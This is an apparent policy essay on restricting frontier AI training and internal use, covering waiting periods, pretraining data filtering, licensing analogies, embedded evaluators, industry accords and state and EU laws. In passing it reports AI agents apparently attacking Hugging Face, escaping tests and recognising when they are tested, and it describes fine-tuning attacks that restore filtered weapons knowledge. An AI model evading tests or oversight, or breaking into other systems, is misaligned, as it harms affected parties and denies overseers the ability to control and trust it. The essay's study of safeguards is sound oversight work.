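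A waiting period on internal use, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule, addresses this more directly than a halt to pretraining. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

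| Restriction | Estimated delay to AI capabilities (median) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated |

Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The comparison still seems broadly right, because the delays add up when every model has to wait, unlike the delay from a single late start.

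Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He doubts that researchers will know how to align an AI far more capable than people within a year or two. If they need many years, a policy that restricts only releases lets companies build such a system long before anyone can control it.

Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and he has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a serious gap in the case for continuing, because a company can stop in time only if it recognises the danger while it is still training. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

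### A comparison in invented units

Suppose releasing a model immediately would cause 100 units of harm, and training it and using it internally would cause another 10. Delaying the release until good filters are ready would mean losing 30 units of sales and benefits to users. Halting development until better security is ready would mean losing a further 25.

If the delay prevents all the harm after release, the net gain is 100 − 30 = 70 units. Also halting development prevents the other 10 units of harm but loses 25 units, for a net loss of 15. With these numbers, a company should restrict the release and continue training.

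Now suppose the harm before release is 40 units instead of 10, perhaps because the model is better at escaping from tests. The halt then has a net gain of 40 − 25 = 15 units. But the company could also continue training with isolation and monitoring, which would prevent 80% of the harm at a loss of 8 units. The net gain would then be 0.8 × 40 − 8 = 24 units, more than from the halt.

| Harm before release | Gain from a halt | Gain from safeguards |
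|---|---|---|
| 10 | −15 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 24 |
| 85 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 75 | 72 |

The halt becomes the better choice when the harm before release exceeds 85 units, because the 20% that the safeguards miss then outweighs the 17 units they save. It also becomes the better choice if the safeguards are worse than the company thinks. If the harm is 40 units, they must prevent at least 57.5% of it to match the halt. After OpenAI's second breach, in September 2026, a company should not assume that its safeguards will prevent 80% of the harm.

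The calculation assumes the harms are known, but before release a developer would have to guess them from a handful of incidents. A small chance of an irreversible catastrophe may also deserve more weight than its expected harm suggests. Because a halt also delays the release, the two losses partly overlap, and the table may overstate the loss from a halt. On the other hand, the table leaves out what researchers could have learned from the model and how far a company might fall behind its rivals.

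The calculation also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. If the company bears the full 30-unit loss from delaying the release but would bear only a tenth of the 100 units of harm that the delay prevents, it loses 20 units on balance by delaying, though society as a whole gains 70. The calculation also leaves out the concentration of power, which continues after the filters are ready.

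### Leaving the ability out

A developer might avoid part of this choice by training a model that lacks the dangerous ability, so that no thief, careless tester or customer could use it. With 40 units of harm before release and 100 after, as above, halving the danger in the model itself would prevent 70 units across both stages.

The simplest method is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to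 train the model.

The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on subjects close to weapons work but not dangerous in themselves. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated knowledge.

Filtering's advantage over refusals became clear when the researchers attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the filtered-out material, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this quite well, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier protections. Developers usually add those protections after pretraining, when the model already has the knowledge and can only be trained not to reveal it.

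The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a determined group could run a much longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material might be harder to obtain than computing time. The harmless questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker would need experts to assemble harmful material.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the missing information, which a filtered model could use as well as an unfiltered one. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. A model with internet access could look up part of what it hadn't learned, although a person could do the same search without the model.

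Anthropic's study found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They reported a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the original model beat guessing. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge.

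A model that scores only 8.7 points above chance knows little about the subject to begin with, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that knows a lot. The study did not test whether further training could restore the knowledge. Unexpectedly, the classifier that best recognised artificial examples of harmful text did badly on real data. When the researchers used it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one.

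*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later tried to keep models from learning medicine by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Its results suggest that filtering works better on larger models. For models of 1.8 billion weights, it reports an effect on medical knowledge equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training computation. Filtering can also remove useful abilities, since a model that knows nothing about viruses can't help to develop a vaccine.

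Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible solution to that problem, developed by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic. They add extra neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology neurons. The developer can later delete those neurons from the public version and keep them in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

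In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting the neurons worked about as well as filtering, both initially and after a small amount of further training. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. Deleting neurons would also protect less against theft than filtering does, because a thief who stole the complete model would get the virology neurons too.

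Outsiders can't tell how much the leading companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies could certainly afford it but were "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for a model whose weights it published. Filtering is most useful for such models because users can remove other safeguards.

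### What happened with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried something similar for hacking when it trained Opus 4.7. It wrote that it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to reduce them without making the model worse at other work, but it did not explain how. Opus 4.7 is notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming, and the scores Mowshowitz reports show whether it also got better at hacking.

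| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | Not given |

On most of these tests, Opus 4.7 was about as good as its predecessor, as one would hope if the reduction had worked. But its rate of partial exploits in Firefox doubled. We can learn little from Cybench, because both models scored close to the maximum.

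The comparison can't show how much difference Anthropic's efforts made. To measure that, the company would have to train a second Opus 4.7 without them and publish both sets of scores. Opus 4.7 is also less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so the large gap between their scores may have little to do with the experiment.

The next models suggest that an ability can return without anyone aiming for it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when run without safeguards. Opus 5 was better again, although Anthropic did not train it specifically for cyber tasks. Anthropic thought the improvement probably came from the model's greater general ability. Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

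Hacking is probably harder to leave out of a model than weapons biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Growing a dangerous virus takes specific knowledge that most people never write about. A model can find flaws in software mainly by understanding programs, an ability customers pay for. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

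Removing an ability is therefore a good supplement to other restrictions in biology, especially for models whose weights a company intends to publish. It is a poor reason to relax other restrictions on a model that is good at programming. The developer would still need to test for the ability, because it can't assume the removal worked.

### Drug trials and nuclear licensing

METR grouped clinical trials with crash tests, as checks that protect a product's users before it goes on sale. Drug regulators also check before the trials begin. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new drug to people, and must submit the results of animal tests, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The company may start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can stop the trial later. The company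 needs a separate approval to sell the drug.

Permission to test a drug requires less evidence than permission to sell it. A company does not have to prove that a drug works before the first trial, because the trials are meant to find that out. It only has to show that the risk to a few dozen volunteers is reasonable, and it then moves on to hundreds or thousands of people as the evidence improves. An AI developer could likewise face modest requirements for a small training run and stricter ones for a large one, so that it would not have to predict everything about a model in advance, which is impossible.

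Early checks can fail in medicine too. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that animals had tolerated. Doctors gave all six the drug within a short time. European guidelines now advise researchers to treat one person first and wait. OpenAI's test in July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents. Under a similar rule, it would have started with a few.

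An experimental drug does nothing in a locked cabinet, but someone can copy a model's weights without the owner noticing. Nuclear regulation is therefore a closer analogy than drug regulation. In the United States, a company needs a licence even to possess nuclear fuel, and the security requirements depend on the type and amount of material. It traditionally also needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor, and then an operating licence to run it.

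The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows the risk of leaving an important question open until after construction. Its owner finished the reactor in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion, but state and county officials did not believe people could evacuate the area in an accident, and the plant never entered commercial operation. An AI company that waits until a model is trained to ask whether it is safe also risks wasting its investment, and it has a strong motive to conclude that the model is safe.

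Since 1989, US nuclear companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction. The regulator also sets the tests and criteria that the finished plant must meet before the owner may load fuel. AI developers could do something similar by stating before a training run which results would bar them from using the model. They can't copy the whole process, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. In both drug and nuclear regulation, a government agency makes both the early and late decisions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop training in 2026 and when to resume.

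## Who can make a developer keep to its restrictions?

At the start of December 2026, no American agency had the power over AI training that the Food and Drug Administration has over drug trials. A developer's restrictions on its own work depended mostly on its promises, and partly on pressure from competitors and disclosure laws.

### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic made the best-known promise in 2023, when it said it would pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its precautions. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

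Anthropic's main reason was that other companies wouldn't stop just because a careful one did. If the careful company fell behind, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose the advanced models it needs for safety research. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a threshold, and that no company could meet the security requirements for the most dangerous models without outside help.

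These are good reasons against a long pause by one company, but weaker ones against a short pause. Anthropic itself delayed its next pretraining run nine months later without waiting for a rival to do the same. Under the new condition, the pledge lapses in a close race because no company has a significant lead, yet that is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he was worried that danger could now grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

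The timing of such changes also matters. OpenAI, for example, decided to rewrite its framework soon after its warning about Astra. Outsiders can't rely much on a rule that a company can rewrite just as it becomes burdensome. The company may still have good reasons to revise it then, because it learns most about a rule's faults when it first has to apply it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reads this as permission to cut corners once a competitor has. But OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

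This argument makes some sense when the danger is misuse by customers, because OpenAI's filters prevent less harm if anyone can already get an unfiltered model with the same ability. It doesn't apply to training and testing, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test. OpenAI would also have trouble confirming what a rival was doing before the rival released its model.

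### Can outsiders check?

Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining. This is probably true, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement there would expose the company to legal risk. But that risk doesn't give Anthropic a reason to continue the delay until the security work is good enough, and securities law protects investors rather than the people a stolen model might harm.

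In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

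Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine those procedures.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out the promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted information.

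Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators on the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

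OpenAI began its programme on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo may tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

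The assessors work under considerable limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

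The rule about employees matters most when they have bad news to report. An employee who believes the company ended a pause early may not want to say so with the company listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose what they withheld.

Evaluators with good access could probably verify a halt to pretraining, because a frontier run would show up in the records of who used the company's chips and when. The 14-day rule on using new models is harder to check. A researcher can ask a new model for a better training method in a few minutes, and an evaluator would have to decide whether the conversation was safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone will log or check these uses.

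Embedded evaluators also can't order a developer to change what it is doing, a power that helps make bank supervisors effective. A bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators. The evaluators' main means of pressure is a critical report, and OpenAI's release of Astra shows how little that may achieve. Rodriguez writes that Astra recognised about half of its tests and that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

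### Limits that developers would share

A critical report may still matter if competitors have agreed to stop when one is published. In a statement on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed standards for all frontier developers. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, along with other evaluations.

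OpenAI argues that shared standards let progress continue without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. It writes that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

The statement leaves most of the agreement to be worked out. As Tech Trenches points out, it contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. It also doesn't settle who would judge a company's safeguards or what would happen if a company refused to join. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement, and competitors would have an interest in judging each other more harshly than themselves.

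Companies that want to slow down may still fail to do so. Suppose, for example, that companies A and B can each pause training for security work or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B, in invented units that include both profit and the risk of a disaster.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 2 by pausing. A therefore gets 2 more by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both paused.

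An agreement can change this if it penalizes violations. Let P be the penalty and q the chance that others detect a violation. Each company does better by keeping its word if qP is greater than 2. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if detection is certain, or 8 if others would detect only a quarter of violations. Good verification makes a modest penalty effective, but verification without any penalty has no effect here.

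The companies may be more cautious than this. Suppose continuing alone is worth only 7, because the company fears the disaster it might cause. Each company then prefers to pause if the other does, and mainly needs assurance that the other will. If company A thinks company B will pause with probability r, pausing is worth 2 + 6r to A and continuing is worth 4 + 3r, so A should pause if r is above two-thirds. Embedded evaluators could give each company that confidence without the need for penalties.

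OpenAI's complaint about not knowing what other developers do fits the second case. But each company has an incentive to describe itself as cautious, and one company in the first position is enough to upset an agreement. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a pledge, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 53%. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei similarly argues in the second essay that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

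Competition law is another obstacle. Regulators generally treat an agreement between competitors to hold back products as a way of cheating customers, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the closest thing to an industry agreement. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

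The one-page accord calls for each company to have four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring should cover both training and deployment, and the company should ensure that its models don't break into other systems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

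This is useful for restrictions before release because a company can't meet it by testing only the finished product. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its embedded assessors. But the accord doesn't name a capability at which a company must stop, a common auditor or a testing method. In terms of the two-company example, the accord may improve detection, but it adds no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

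The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows its measures to become law later, so it may matter more as a draft of later rules than as an agreement.

### How long restraint by a few could last

Even an agreement among all the American developers would leave out Chinese companies and many of those that publish their models' weights. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but other estimates are similar. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it had put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Both figures are old by the standards of the field.

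Let g be the lead in months of normal progress. If the leaders slow to a fraction s of their normal pace and the followers don't slow, the followers catch up after g / (1 − s) months. A six-month lead lasts six months if the leaders stop, a year if they work at half speed, and two years at three-quarters speed. If one company stops alone and its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival catches up in three months.

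The actual time could be longer than estimated. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and train their models on the leaders' outputs (distillation), so they may slow down when the leaders do. The benchmarks behind these estimates may also understate the gap in dangerous abilities such as finding new ways into defended systems.

Theft of model weights could make a developer's lead much shorter. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, a lead in training gives less protection than it appears to, and a pause to secure the weights could extend the lead even though it delays the next model.

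A lead of 6 to 12 months is long enough to absorb the restrictions that companies imposed in 2026, since six weeks is 12% to 23% of it. It is too short for American companies alone to pause for several years. The margin is smaller within the United States, and not every company has slowed down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

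A longer halt would need China's participation. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, and said that the leading developers would have to take part. According to Scientific American, it offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a training run happens in a data centre that may look much like any other.

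### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, such as the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Critical safety incidents must be reported too, usually within 15 days.

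SB 53 somewhat strengthens voluntary promises, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons for the change. The law doesn't require developers to get permission to train a model or use it internally.

A company can limit this effect by promising less in its legally enforceable document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework contains practices that OpenAI says go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prepares one submission for the law and another "for real". The separation has some justification, because companies might publish fewer ambitious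 promises if breaking any of them could bring a fine. But it means California probably can't enforce the most demanding promises. A $1 million fine would also be small for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share offering.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as transparency laws. Such laws require developers to disclose how they handle risk, but let them decide whether to train a model.

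The European Union's AI Act goes further on assessment. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, protect them against theft and reduce their risks, including those that arise during development. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

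The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it controls those stages less firmly than this list suggests. The accompanying Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and to go ahead with development or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is a capability gate on training, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused. The Commission probably has no practical way to restrict a company that keeps a model in-house in the United States and never offers it in Europe.

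| Measure | Disclosure | Assessment | Permission | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, incidents, summaries for the state | The developer describes and carries out its own | Not required | Explicitly covers internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Not required | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notices and reports to the Commission | Required | Not required in advance; the Commission can restrict models on the market | The Code covers development |
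| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Required, with outside tests | Authorities could block a model | Covers both |

The federal government's review of advanced models is voluntary. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for it by 1 August. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

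Courts can act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such a suit may make other developers more careful, but it doesn't involve reviewing the next training run.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

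1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
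3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The agency in charge could extend the wait.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain capability level without matching safety and security.

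The fifth principle would turn capability gating into law and apply it to training. The waiting period depends much less on measurement, since the agency has to establish only that a model is much more capable than its predecessors and when its training ended. Amodei calls it a "control rod" for the automation of AI research, in a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, its researchers would be without the newest one for half to three-quarters of the time. The company might avoid some of the waiting by splitting a large improvement into several small ones, so the law would have to count them together.

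Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new law.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they have enough force. He doesn't see how to write a risk-report requirement that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't formally meet without taking it seriously. The major developers already test their models before release, so compulsory tests change little unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block is meant to provide those consequences, but it depends on thresholds and standards that Amodei hasn't written.

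An earlier draft bill raises doubts about how much of this Anthropic wants in practice. According to Tech Trenches, the company had been promoting the draft in Congress before it became public in October. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said within days that it would revise that provision.

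A judge could hardly apply the test of imminent risk to a model still in training, because the danger would usually depend on what people or the model did later. The November principles would let the authorities act much earlier. Anthropic may have changed its mind in the six weeks between the two documents, or Amodei may have described an ideal while the lobbyists described what they thought could pass. The next bill the company supports will be better evidence of its position than either document.

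### The case against binding rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan relies entirely on the regulator. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, he says that Amodei takes great care to align AI but ignores how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep others out. Tech Trenches likewise argues that compliance costs would favor large companies. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million.

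Amodei's proposal partly addresses these concerns. It would apply only at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't cover a small company that builds products on other people's models. The waiting period would also slow the leaders more than a follower whose models don't advance the frontier. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost with less money, and companies that advise on the thresholds could choose ones that suit their own methods. Published criteria, a right of appeal, and evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay would reduce the danger of capture.

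Others doubt the regulator's competence more than its honesty. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in early 2026, acknowledged that the public relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well. But it opposed mandatory standards because its author doubted that policymakers could design them. This objection is strong against detailed thresholds, which even the developers can't define well. It is weaker against incident reports, embedded evaluators or a fixed waiting period, which require less technical foresight.

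Foreign competition is the objection with the most political weight. According to InfoCom, Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for milder rules, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. The estimates of China's lag support him to the extent that American developers would lose their lead if rules stopped them for years while China continued.

Amodei replies that the United States can extend the lead by other means. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, protect weights and secret methods, and act against distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The argument works for delays of weeks or months. It also depends on enforcing the export controls, and China may respond to them by investing more in its own chips.

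Some critics reject the proposal for the opposite reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would stop a company from continuing just because it had passed a weak test, but officials would still have to decide in advance which training runs would produce such a system.

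Any strong law will be hard to enact while Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without weakening the bill.

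He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already support, and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. One of his examples would restrict training directly. Because nobody in Congress wants China to steal American weights, a law could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own delay, but under such a law someone outside the company could decide when the security work was finished.
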